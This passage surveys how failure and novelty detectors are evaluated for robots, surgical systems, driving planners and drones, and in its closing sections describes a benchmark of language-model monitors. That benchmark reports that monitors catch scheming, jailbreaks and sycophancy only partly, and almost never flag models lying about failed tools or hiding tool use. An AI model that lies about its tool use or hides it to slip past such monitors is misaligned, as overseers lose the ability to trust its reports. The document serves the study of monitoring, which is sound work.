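Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. The table gives the number of test runs, with the share that succeeded in brackets.

| Task | What they changed | Familiar runs | Novel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | 100 (89%) | 300 (57%) |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | 200 (60%) | 600 (36%) |
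| Push a T-shaped object into place (simulated) | Shape and size of the object | 150 (40%) | 150 (29%) |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | Position and twist of the rope | 0 | 20 (50%) |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | Starting position of the chair | 0 | 20 (67%) |

About 430 of the 700 successful runs in simulation, and all of those on real robots, took place under novel conditions, so FIPER's false-alarm rate covers benign novelty.

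Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER flagged 91% of the failed runs and 35% of the successful ones. Römer and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. It was 0.67 for the novelty signal alone, 0.74 for the uncertainty signal alone and 0.78 when both were required. Raising an alarm when either signal fired caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes. Novelty alone was a poor sign of failure, and also requiring uncertain plans removed many of the false alarms.

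The 35% comes from the thresholds without a guarantee. With the other two kinds of threshold, FIPER flagged 13% and 16% of successes and caught 59% and 72% of failures. Römer and colleagues averaged these results over false-alarm limits between 1% and 10%, so the false-alarm rate was two to three times the average limit. Novel successes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, probably explain much of the excess. The small calibration sets and training the novelty signal on the same runs that set the thresholds may also have contributed.

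Every test run in the two real tasks was novel, so any alarm on a successful run was an alarm on benign novelty. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the pretzel and 0.96 on the chair, so it flagged at most 30% of the successful pretzel runs and at most 8% of the successful chair runs. An existing novelty detector based on distance to clusters of familiar observations had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the chair. It raised its alarm at the start of practically every run, successful or not.

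Römer and colleagues also found that both of FIPER's signals were higher on average in familiar runs that failed than in novel runs that succeeded, which is the order an operator would want. But averages can hide a lot of overlap. The clustering detector's averages also differed clearly between failures and successes, yet it flagged 76% of the successes. All the results are somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's threshold type and length of stretch by its performance on these same tasks.

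In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested FIPER's novelty signal on its own, including on tasks that were new to the detector but not to the policy. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it had been trained on all six simulated tasks. They recorded 600 runs, half of them failures. When the novelty signal had learned from successful runs of all six tasks, its AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones was 0.87. When it had learned from only three tasks and was tested on the other three, its AUROC averaged 0.66 over all 20 ways of choosing the three. In the same test, the AUROC of FIPER's uncertainty signal rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and that of SAFE, a monitor that learns from labelled failures, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. An unfamiliar task apparently raised the novelty score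 in successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Successes without novelty in a surgical test

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a much lower false-alarm rate in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, but on successful runs of a different kind. Two of the robot's four tasks were in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two were on real hardware with synthetic tissue (pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube).

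Their detector uses a world model trained only on successful demonstrations. Given four recent camera images and the commanded movements, the world model turns random noise into a prediction of the image features four steps later. The detector reverses this process to compute the noise that would have produced the features of the actual image. Its score is the distance of that noise from the centre of its usual distribution, and the threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs.

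The test had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Annotators marked when each failure began, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came at or after that moment. The table compares this detector with five others, with separate results for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera.

| Score | Wrist: failures detected | Wrist: false alarms | Fixed: failures detected | Fixed: false alarms |
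|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed world model | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |
| The same without commanded movements | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Novelty of the observation, by a density model | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| Novelty of the observation, by FIPER's method | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| World model's prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| World model's uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

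Prediction error is the usual score for detectors built on world models, but here it missed more than three quarters of the failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that it penalises ordinary variation because it compares the camera image with a single predicted outcome. Their uncertainty score, adapted from the one Ward and colleagues used, does not depend on the actual outcome.

Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures by adding blood droplets to the image, placing an extra needle in the scene, freezing the camera or forcing the gripper open. They made no such changes in the 80 successful runs, so the false-alarm rate of 2.5% (two runs out of 80) covers only ordinary successes. The detector flagged all ten failed runs with an extra needle, but the test included no successful run with an extra needle in view. It also flagged all 40 failed runs with blood droplets, on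 average 0.07 seconds after the marked onset, so it was probably reacting to the droplets themselves.

The other 90 failures are better evidence, because the robot failed by itself in the same conditions as the successful runs, so novelty introduced by the experimenters cannot explain why they were detected. The detector caught 88% of these failures from the wrist camera, but only 20% from the fixed camera. It caught 99% of the induced failures from the wrist camera. To measure alarms on benign novelty, Huang and colleagues could repeat each intervention until some runs succeed and report the false-alarm rate on those runs separately.

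### When the failure begins

Römer and colleagues count any alarm in a failed run as a detection, even though the alarm may have nothing to do with the failure. Their summary measure gives a detection at step $t$ a credit of $1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the maximum run length. The score is the mean of the average credit over failed runs and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A detector that flags every run at the first step scores 0.5. Their detector, FIPER, scored 0.65, and the best earlier method scored 0.60.

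In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) measured how many alarms come too early. They trained two kinds of monitor for vision-language-action models on successful and failed runs. The dense monitor uses all the activations in one layer of the policy's network. The sparse monitor first separates those activations into features that each track one concept, such as the gripper being near the bowl.

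In simulation, their rule places the failure onset at the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the first task stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. On two sets of simulated tasks, 29% to 38% of the dense monitor's alarms in failed runs came before the onset, compared with 7% to 21% for a version of the sparse monitor.

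A score that ignores the onset of failure counts all of these alarms as correct. If a monitor flags 90% of failed runs and a third of those alarms come before anything has gone wrong, only 60% of the failed runs have an alarm during the failure. Some early alarms may be real warnings, since the rule can mark the onset later than the robot's actual mistake. The dense monitor flagged only 2% and 7% of the successful runs on the same two sets, so its early alarms were not random. The failed runs already differed from the successful ones in some way, perhaps in the layout of the objects.

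Differences in run length can also inflate a detector's AUROC. Failed runs often continue to the step limit, while successful runs stop when the robot finishes, and evaluators usually score each run by its highest-scoring step. If successful runs last 100 steps and failed runs last 300, a detector that outputs a random number at every step has an AUROC of 0.75. The highest of the 400 numbers from one run of each kind is equally likely to fall on any step, so it comes from the failed run three times in four.

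Most of the extra steps come after the failure. Ahmed and colleagues found that 64% to 66% of the frames in failed simulated runs showed the failure, because the robot carried on long after its mistake. The share was 9% to 14% on their real robot, because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. If a 300-step run fails at step 105 and the detector reacts 60 steps later, it still flags 135 of the 195 frames after the onset, but it would flag none if an operator stopped the run 20 steps after the failure.

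Ahmed and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 for one policy in simulation and 0.60 to 0.84 for another on the real robot, where the intervals for the main monitors include chance. They argue that the number of runs does not explain the gap, because simulated data cut down to the same number of runs still gave a median AUROC of at least 0.86. In another simulator, they scored only the opening frames, where run length does not indicate the outcome, and AUROCs were 0.58 to 0.72. Part of that drop is not due to run length, because in one of the two tasks most failures happened after the scored frames.

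Römer and colleagues noticed the same effect. Adding up a score over the whole run sometimes raised accuracy, but mainly because failed runs last longer. The monitor that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose has elapsed time built into it. They train a simple model to read, from the policy's activations, the share of the task still to do, $\hat\zeta_t$, and compare it with the share expected at step $t$ when successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average:

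$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

After step $\mu$ the expected share is negative, so the score keeps rising even if the model estimates that nothing is left to do. In simulation, the monitor's AUROC was 0.91 for whole runs and 0.79 for single frames. Run length may partly explain the whole-run figure. The monitor would also flag a robot that is merely slow.

### An audit of driving monitors

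Vehicle researchers can label thousands of frames without needing a crash by comparing a system's output with recorded human driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) does this for VAD and LaneSegNet, which both take camera images as input. VAD plans a path for the next three seconds, as six points, and LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes.

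They computed novelty in the same way for both. They reduced a system's internal features, either of the camera image or of the bird's-eye view the network builds from its cameras, to 128 numbers per frame. They then fitted a mixture of 32 or 64 normal distributions to the training frames and scored each test frame by how improbable it was under that mixture. For comparison, they trained small networks on frames labelled as failures or non-failures.

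A frame counted as a planner failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it hit a road user that the human had avoided. Of the 5,119 test frames, 1,606 (31.37%) were failures.

| Monitor for the planner | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the front-camera image | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye view | 0.526 |
| Trained on the vehicle's state, such as its speed, and the driving command | 0.753 |
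| Trained on the planned path and the driving command | 0.815 |
| Trained on the planner's internal features | 0.844 |
| Trained on the vehicle's state, driving command and planned path | 0.900 |
| Trained on all of these | 0.890 |

The driving command tells the planner which way to go, such as left. If a vehicle rejected the 20% of frames that the 0.900 monitor scored highest, it would fail on 17% of the rest. Rejecting the most novel camera images instead would leave the failure rate close to 31%.

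Advani and colleagues took their training and test frames from the same collection of drives and did not introduce a shift. Their result is strong evidence that novelty does not track this planner's failures in ordinary driving, but it does not show how the novelty score would behave on the first snowy day. They ask for tests under further shifts.

Novelty predicted failures better on the map model. A map frame counted as a failure if the predicted lane lines were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. On 4,439 frames, novelty had an AUROC of 0.729 when measured on the bird's-eye view and 0.679 when measured on the road area of the camera images. A monitor trained on failure labels reached 0.773 with the same bird's-eye features, and one trained on the model's predicted lanes reached 0.825. The 16% of frames that the bird's-eye novelty score flagged had an average error of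 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 for the rest.

The difference may arise because unfamiliar roads are harder to map, while a planner's disagreement with a human driver depends more on what the driver meant to do. Advani and colleagues also kept the four quarters of the bird's-eye view separate for the map model but averaged over the whole view for the planner, which may have discarded useful information. The planner's novelty scores and its trained internal monitor also use different features, so labels alone may not account for the gap between 0.526 and 0.844.

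The audit mainly tested whether a monitor needs access to a system's internal features. Adding these features to the best monitor without such access gave no statistically clear improvement for either system. For a vehicle maker, labelled failures and the system's own outputs were more useful than its internal features.

### Changing the definition of failure

The planner's label is only loosely connected to danger. After three seconds, the planned position was more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79.2% of the eligible frames, but more than 1 metre to the side in only 31.5%. Much of the disagreement is about speed and timing, so a planner that brakes a little earlier than the human can be marked as failing. The label also depends on the planned path, which gives an advantage to a monitor that receives the path as input. Advani and colleagues therefore tried several other definitions.

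| Definition of a planner failure | Internal features | State, command and path |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Over 1 m to the side of the human's path after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 |
| Direction differs from the human's by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Touches the edge of the road where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 |

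The first three definitions measure disagreement with a driver, and the monitors do well on them. The last two measure closeness to something the car could hit, which depends on geometry that the second monitor does not receive. These two apply to 15% and 13% of frames and are closest to what an operator fears, but both monitors do worst on them. The novelty scores of 0.500 and 0.526 are for the combined label of distance and collisions, so they do not show how well novelty would pick out near passes.

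### Sharp curves and pooled scores

The AUROC for direction was 0.922, but a monitor that received only the driving command reached 0.795. That monitor scores well without any information about whether the planner is right, because the planner's direction rarely differs from the human's on a straight road and often differs in a turn.

Suppose a test has 800 frames of straight driving, 20 of them failures, and 200 frames of turning, 80 of them failures. A monitor outputs 1 for a turn and 0 otherwise. Pairing each of the 100 failures with each of the 900 other frames gives 90,000 pairs. In 62,400 pairs, the failure is a turn and the other frame is straight, so the failure scores higher. In 25,200 pairs, both frames are turns or both are straight, so the scores tie and count half. The AUROC is (62,400 + 12,600)/90,000 = 0.83, although the monitor cannot tell failed turns from successful ones.

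Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Within sharply curved paths, where most of these failures occur, every monitor performed near chance. The pattern was weaker for failures to the side of the human's path, which occurred in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best AUROC for these failures was only about 0.70.

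A vehicle already has its driving command, so an alarm at every turn would give its operator no new information. Evaluators can detect this problem by computing AUROC separately for each driving regime. Novelty scores need the same check. If a car fails more often at night, a score that only reacts to darkness will have a good AUROC over day and night combined, even if it cannot distinguish a safe night drive from a dangerous one.

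### Limits of outcome labels

The driving results are open-loop, meaning no vehicle drove the planned paths. Every frame starts from the human driver's position, so small errors cannot build up, and other road users do not react to the planner's choices. Advani and colleagues describe near passes and contact with the road edge as proxies for safety in actual driving. Under their rule, a path that passes 90 centimetres from a parked car at walking pace is a failure, but one that leads to a crash after five seconds may not be. Viewers of dashcam video can instead mark hazards without reference to any planner's path.

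Real robots do act on their plans, but the recorded sets of failures are small. Römer and colleagues had ten failed and ten successful runs of a pretzel task, and a false-alarm rate of 30% on ten runs is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 real runs for each of six tasks, half of them failures. On a coffee-bean pouring task, their own single-frame monitor had an AUROC of 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it did not. Training on the task should raise the AUROC, so a difference that large in the opposite direction probably reflects too little data.

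Researchers often deliberately create unusual conditions to collect enough failures, which makes failure more strongly correlated with novelty than it would be in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, moved and rotated objects until one of their policies failed in 30% of its runs.

Like labels from paired runs, outcome labels hold only for the policy that produced the runs. In FIPER's simulated tasks, changed conditions raised the failure rate by 32 percentage points for sorting, 24 for stacking and 11 for pushing the T-shaped object. With a tolerance of 15 points, the changes to sorting and stacking are hazardous and those to pushing are benign. The pushing changes look mild partly because the policy already failed in 60% of familiar runs. The labels also depend on how success is defined. Römer and colleagues counted a stacking run as successful if the robot put one of the three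 blocks in the target area, because it rarely stacked all three.

A successful run is not necessarily a safe one. Some success rules cover side effects. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, for example, requires the robot to pick up a spoon without pushing another off the plate. Other rules check only the end result, so if a delivery robot clips a child's bicycle on its way to the right door, the run still counts as a success and any alarm before the collision counts as a false alarm.

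## Labels made by people and by judge models

An outcome label can be assigned only after a run ends, but a person can judge a scene dangerous before anything has happened. For robot runs, people did part of the labelling by marking when a run began to fail. In other evaluations, a person or a judge model decides the whole label. The label is then an opinion, so an evaluator needs to know how often the labellers are wrong and whether their mistakes favour the detector under test.

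### Hazards in dashcam video

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 200 dashcam videos of rare or novel road hazards. Kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags appear among ordinary cars and pedestrians. University and high-school students labelled the objects in every frame, supervised by graduate students and professors, and annotators proposed and reviewed every label. They also marked when the driver began to react. In a competition based on the videos, a system must decide frame by frame whether the driver has started to react, pick out the hazardous objects and name them.

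The reaction label depends less than the others on the annotators' own idea of danger, because a driver whose safety was at stake thought something needed a response. But it gives only the time of the hazard. The frame at that moment contains between 1 and 18 potential hazards, most often 3, so the annotators still have to decide which one the driver was responding to. To discourage guessing, the competition divides the number of correct picks by the number of true hazards or the number of picks, whichever is larger. If only one of three candidates is a true hazard, a system that picks all three scores 1/3, the same as the average score for one random guess.

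Drivers also miss some hazards and react to harmless things. A driver may not notice a cyclist in her blind spot, or may brake hard for a plastic bag. Some reactions, such as easing slightly off the accelerator, may not be visible on the video. Reactions also come late, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in each second the driver takes to respond. If an evaluator treats every frame before the reaction as safe, an alarm one second earlier counts as a false alarm, even though drivers would most want that early warning.

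An evaluator could have an out-of-distribution detector score the novelty of every labelled object in these videos, then count the true hazards as positives and the other potential hazards as negatives. Many negatives would be ordinary vehicles, which account for over 100,000 of the annotations. A detector that responds only to novelty could then do well, because a kangaroo on the road is both rarer and more dangerous than a parked car. Comparing the kangaroo with the plastic bag would be a harder test.

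The successor benchmark, *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), has better negatives. It combines the original videos with two other dashcam collections, about 700 videos in total. Each video has a label for hazard, accident or no incident, along with the severity of any crash, the road users involved and the time left before the hazard. Evaluators can use the time labels to give credit for early alarms. Four annotation teams and several vision-language models wrote captions, and people verified the models' captions. The organisers keep several captions for each incident because people describe the same hazard in different ways.

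People may also disagree about whether there is a hazard at all, and neither paper reports how often the annotators agreed. If four teams labelled the same clips separately, their agreement would be easy to measure.

### One annotator and a five-second look

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *INSIGHT*, had one annotator label 1,000 still images from a large collection of driving videos. The annotator saw each image for at most five seconds and used driving experience to draw a box around the area most likely to become hazardous, such as a car about to merge or a pedestrian who might step out. Two other people reviewed 100 of the images and settled any disagreements by discussion.

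Chen and colleagues call the result a consensus label set for the entire dataset, but only one person labelled the other 900 images. They do not report how often the reviewers disagreed before the discussion, which would show how far to trust those 900 labels.

Every image, even one of an empty motorway, also has exactly one hazard area. The labels therefore rank areas within an image by danger but do not separate dangerous images from safe ones, so an evaluator could not use them to count false alarms.

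Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 900 of the images and tested it on the other 100. The version they chose had a mean squared error of 2,323 pixels squared, which puts its points typically about 48 pixels from the annotator's in an image 1,280 pixels wide. That is close, but it measures how well the model imitates one person. If a second person's points were typically 100 pixels from the first person's, the model would have learned the first annotator's habits. Chen and colleagues compare their model only with two untrained ones, which have identical errors of about 753 pixels, probably because neither produced usable coordinates. A rule that always picks the average hazard point would also be a useful comparison, since most of the points probably lie on the road ahead.

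### What label errors do to a detector's score

The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people each marked a random 10% of a set of clips as hazardous, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the clips on average. Two people who each mark 10% and agree on 90% of the clips therefore have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

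Label errors change a detector's AUROC in a predictable way if they have nothing to do with its scores. Let $A$ be the AUROC against the true labels, $a$ the share of true hazards among the inputs labelled hazardous, and $b$ their share among the inputs labelled safe. Pair a random input labelled hazardous with a random one labelled safe. The labels are the right way round with probability $a(1-b)$ and reversed with probability $(1-a)b$. Otherwise both inputs are of the same kind and the comparison is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives

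$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 100 of 1,000 clips are hazardous and an annotator marks 100 as hazardous, 80 of them correctly, then $a$ is 0.80 and $b$ is 20/900, or 0.02. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.81 against these labels, and a perfect one would score 0.89. The annotator's kappa against the truth is 0.78, which equals $a-b$ whenever the annotator marks the right number of clips as hazardous. Two annotators who made such mistakes independently would agree on 93% of the clips but have a kappa of 0.60. An evaluator can therefore use agreement between annotators to estimate how high any detector could score.

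Random labelling errors make all detectors look worse, but errors that are more common on novel objects can inflate a novelty detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector gives the same spread of scores to 100 hazardous novel objects and 100 harmless ones, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The annotators find the 20 strangest harmless objects alarming and mark them as hazardous, and the detector also scores these 20 highest among the harmless objects. They now outscore every object labelled safe, while the real hazards outscore those objects 60% of the time. The measured AUROC rises to (100 × 0.6 + 20 × 1)/120 = 0.67, although the detector cannot distinguish hazardous objects from harmless ones. Checking agreement between annotators would not reveal the errors if all of them found the same objects alarming.

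### Severity tables

Engineers can make judgements more consistent by writing them down in advance. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, did this for a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. The drone photographs the ground from about 50 metres and looks for a landing zone. The evaluation uses images in which every pixel already has one of eight categories, and the engineers rated the categories:

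| What is on the ground | Rating |
|---|---|
| Road, building, parked or moving car | Forbidden |
| Tree | 3 |
| Background (anything outside the other seven categories) | 2 |
| Person | 1 |
| Low vegetation | 0 |

A zone with any forbidden pixel has a hazard score of 1. For any other zone, let $m_l$ be the share of its pixels in category $l$ and $s_l$ the rating of that category. The hazard score is

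$$H = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \sum_l m_l s_l$$

Dividing by 3, the highest rating, puts the weighted average between 0 and 1, and the factor of a half leaves a gap between the scores of allowed and forbidden zones. A zone that is 60% grass, 30% trees and 10% people has a weighted sum of 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, so its hazard score is 1/6, or 0.17. It has no forbidden pixels, so its label is "safe", and a monitor that rejects it raises a false alarm. If a corner of the zone touched a road, the zone would score 1 and be labelled "unsafe".

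A zone completely full of people also scores 0.17. The engineers gave people a low rating because the drone comes down by parachute, and they rated trees as riskier because nobody can see what is underneath. They note that the ratings rest on their own understanding of the problem and that other settings might need different values. Other researchers have treated roads as good landing places because they are flat. A table makes every label consistent with the judgement behind it, but another team's table could reverse a given label.

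The same ratings can label a whole shift. Guerin and colleagues altered the images in five ways and measured how much less hazardous, on average, the drone's chosen zone was than the spot where it would land if it just opened its parachute. Altering the image does not change the ground at that spot, so if this benefit falls, the chosen zone is more hazardous. The last column applies a tolerance of 0.05.

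| Change to the image | Benefit of choosing a zone | Rise in hazard | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.502 | | |
| Brightness | 0.396 | 0.106 | Hazardous |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.175 | Hazardous |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.181 | Hazardous |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.002 | Benign |
| Pixel trap | 0.519 | −0.017 | Benign |

These averages cover only 70 images, and the change in brightness would count as benign with a tolerance of 0.15. Still, the labels cover both hazardous and benign shifts to the same pictures, so an evaluator could run a novelty detector on them and check whether it gives foggy images higher scores than images with shifted pixels.

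Carmakers use a more general table from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones), exposure from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (common ones), and controllability from C1 (most drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (few could). Each scale also has a zero class for events that need no rating. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Events with lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

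Suppose a fault stops a car from braking for a cyclist who has fallen on an unlit country road. An engineer might rate this severity S3, exposure E2 and controllability C3, which total 8 and give level B. The same fault on a busy city street might be rated E4, which would raise it to level D. If an evaluator counted only levels C and D as hazardous, the country road would be labelled benign and the city street hazardous, although the cyclist's injuries would be the same.

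The levels determine how carefully engineers must design a component, so it makes sense that they count how often a situation arises. They work less well as hazard labels for a novelty detector because novel situations tend to be rare, and their low exposure rating lowers their level. The base rate $\pi$ in the expected cost formula already accounts for rarity, so an evaluator could set the cost of a missed hazard from severity and controllability alone. The standard also deals with faults, whereas a camera system that misreads a strange object may be working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that case.

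### A judge model for inserted hazards

A table cannot rate a scene that nobody described in advance, and asking people to rate every scene is slow. Some evaluators use a judge model instead, usually a large language model that follows a written rubric. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used one to grade driving planners that explain themselves in words before planning a path. The test had five steps:

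1. Run the planner on 66 real driving scenes from Germany.
2. Have Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model made by Google, paint one hazard into each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a car on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist.
3. Run the planner again on the altered image.
4. Show Gemini both images, both of the planner's answers and a comparison of the two paths, without revealing what it was asked to insert.
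5. Have it score the planner's reasoning, its path and the fit between them as 0, 1 or 2, and count only a 2 as a success.

The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained to keep its words and actions consistent scored 7.6% on the overall measure, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. They describe this as 1.6 times better, but the difference is five scenes versus three, so the two models could have tied if the judge had graded two scenes differently.

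Foutter and colleagues calibrated the judge model on a separate set of altered scenes that people had scored on the same three scales. They used the human scores to refine the rubric's wording and the output format, then froze the prompt before the final test. They do not report how many scenes were in this set or how often the judge agreed with the human scores, so readers cannot tell how much the calibration helped.

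They do report agreement for a different task, in which Gemini judged whether the steps in a planner's reasoning were consistent with each other. Four people labelled 100 examples for each of five kinds of step. Gemini matched the majority label on 87% to 95% of the examples that had one, with a kappa of 0.52 to 0.83. Both figures were lowest for whether the planner's justification followed from its description of the scene. Gemini's kappa there was about the same as the average kappa between two of the people, so it was roughly as reliable as another person, though people were not very reliable either. If hazard labels had a kappa of 0.52 against the truth, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.71.

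Gemini both invents the hazards and grades the responses, so a kind of danger it tends to overlook may be missing from both the scenes and the grading. The test also has no harmless insertions, so a planner that slowed down for any new object, including a bicycle leaning against a wall, could do well on it. Painting the same cyclist onto a separate cycle path would provide a harmless comparison, much as the null-trap scenes did for household robots.

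### Misbehaviour held out of training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) directly tested novelty scores on monitors for language models. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a kind of misbehaviour that was not in their training data. For their benchmark, MOOD, Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour.

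Feng and colleagues took prompts from an existing dataset and had a language model write replies with a chosen level of harmful intent. A judge model then scored how harmful each reply actually was, and that score determined whether the conversation was labeled safe or unsafe. The training set has 85,164 of these conversations.

Each test conversation gets its label from the dataset it belongs to, so every conversation in the extreme sycophancy set, for example, counts as a failure. These labels track harm, unlike the source labels in image benchmarks, because Feng and colleagues chose or wrote each set to show a particular kind of misbehaviour. They used a judge model to check that each kind was present in its test set and absent from the training set. The judge usually flagged less than 1% of the training samples, and most of those were false positives.

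MOOD also includes a benign shift, a set of 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, so the test can compare hazardous novelty with harmless novelty.

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two novelty scores. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those for safe conversations. They added a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score, using the largest weight that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They set every threshold to flag 1% of the familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of each set that the monitors flagged.

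| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
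| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Safe, in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both novelty scores. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations; over the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. The gain is uneven and depends on the threshold. When the monitors could flag only 0.5% of the familiar safe conversations, the reported average rose by less than two points.

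The version with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but less than 2% of the insecure code, so it ranked the harmless set as more dangerous. Perplexity caused far fewer false alarms, but it missed lies about tools because it averages over every word and only a few words in those lies are unusual.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check benign novelty and add it to the training data. After they included 20 Swahili conversations when fitting the Mahalanobis detector, it flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, still more than seven times the 1% target, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The fix needed few examples, but somebody has to notice each benign shift and confirm that it is harmless. The result covers only one language, so it does not show how many such fixes a real service would need.

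A judge model that is usually right can still be useless when false alarms must be rare. Feng and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each conversation followed a written set of principles. At the 1% false-alarm threshold, five of the six models caught none of the unsafe conversations, familiar or new. They occasionally gave safe conversations low ratings, so the threshold had to be set so low that no unsafe conversation scored below it. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

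### Dangers that the labeller did not foresee

People and judge models can label only the dangers they recognise, and a table can label only the dangers it includes. The drone's table classes ponds as "background", so a zone that is entirely water scores 0.33 and counts as safe. MOOD gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Its guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had labels for, but only 31% of the new kinds.

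Review, multiple labellers and checks against outcomes can each reduce labelling errors, but they correct different kinds. A reviewer catches slips, such as a box drawn around the wrong car. Using several labellers reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Neither method helps when everyone makes the same mistake. For example, three people may all mistake black ice in a photograph for wet tarmac and label the road safe.

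Outcomes can reveal that mistake, because cars skid on the ice. Chen and colleagues took their images from videos, so an evaluator could watch what happened next in each marked area. Annotators of dashcam clips can already do this. However, the absence of an accident is weak evidence that a scene is safe. If a scene leads to an accident one time in a hundred, it will look harmless in about 99 of every 100 recordings.

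People can judge familiar kinds of danger accurately. The volunteers who spotted nearly all of the simulated household traps had lifelong experience with heavy objects falling. People have much less experience with language models that hide their use of tools, so they are unlikely to judge that behavior as accurately.

Labelling more kinds of danger also helps with kinds that nobody has labelled. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven held-out kinds and tested them on the remaining one. Average recall on the left-out kind was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model and 39% with both novelty scores. Part of the gain came from similarities between the kinds, two of which involve deception about tools. Recall rose from 37% to 82% for scheming and from 3% to 41% for hidden tool use, but was only 2% for insecure code, which has little in common with the others.

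## Labels that arrive from systems in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can learn the outcomes of many of its decisions. A delivery robot's operator learns within hours which parcels arrived broken, while a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers defaulted. These outcomes reflect the conditions the system meets, including dangers that no annotator thought of. The operator can use them to label a whole shift harmful or benign by comparing average loss before and after deployment.

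### A stream of inputs and a single input

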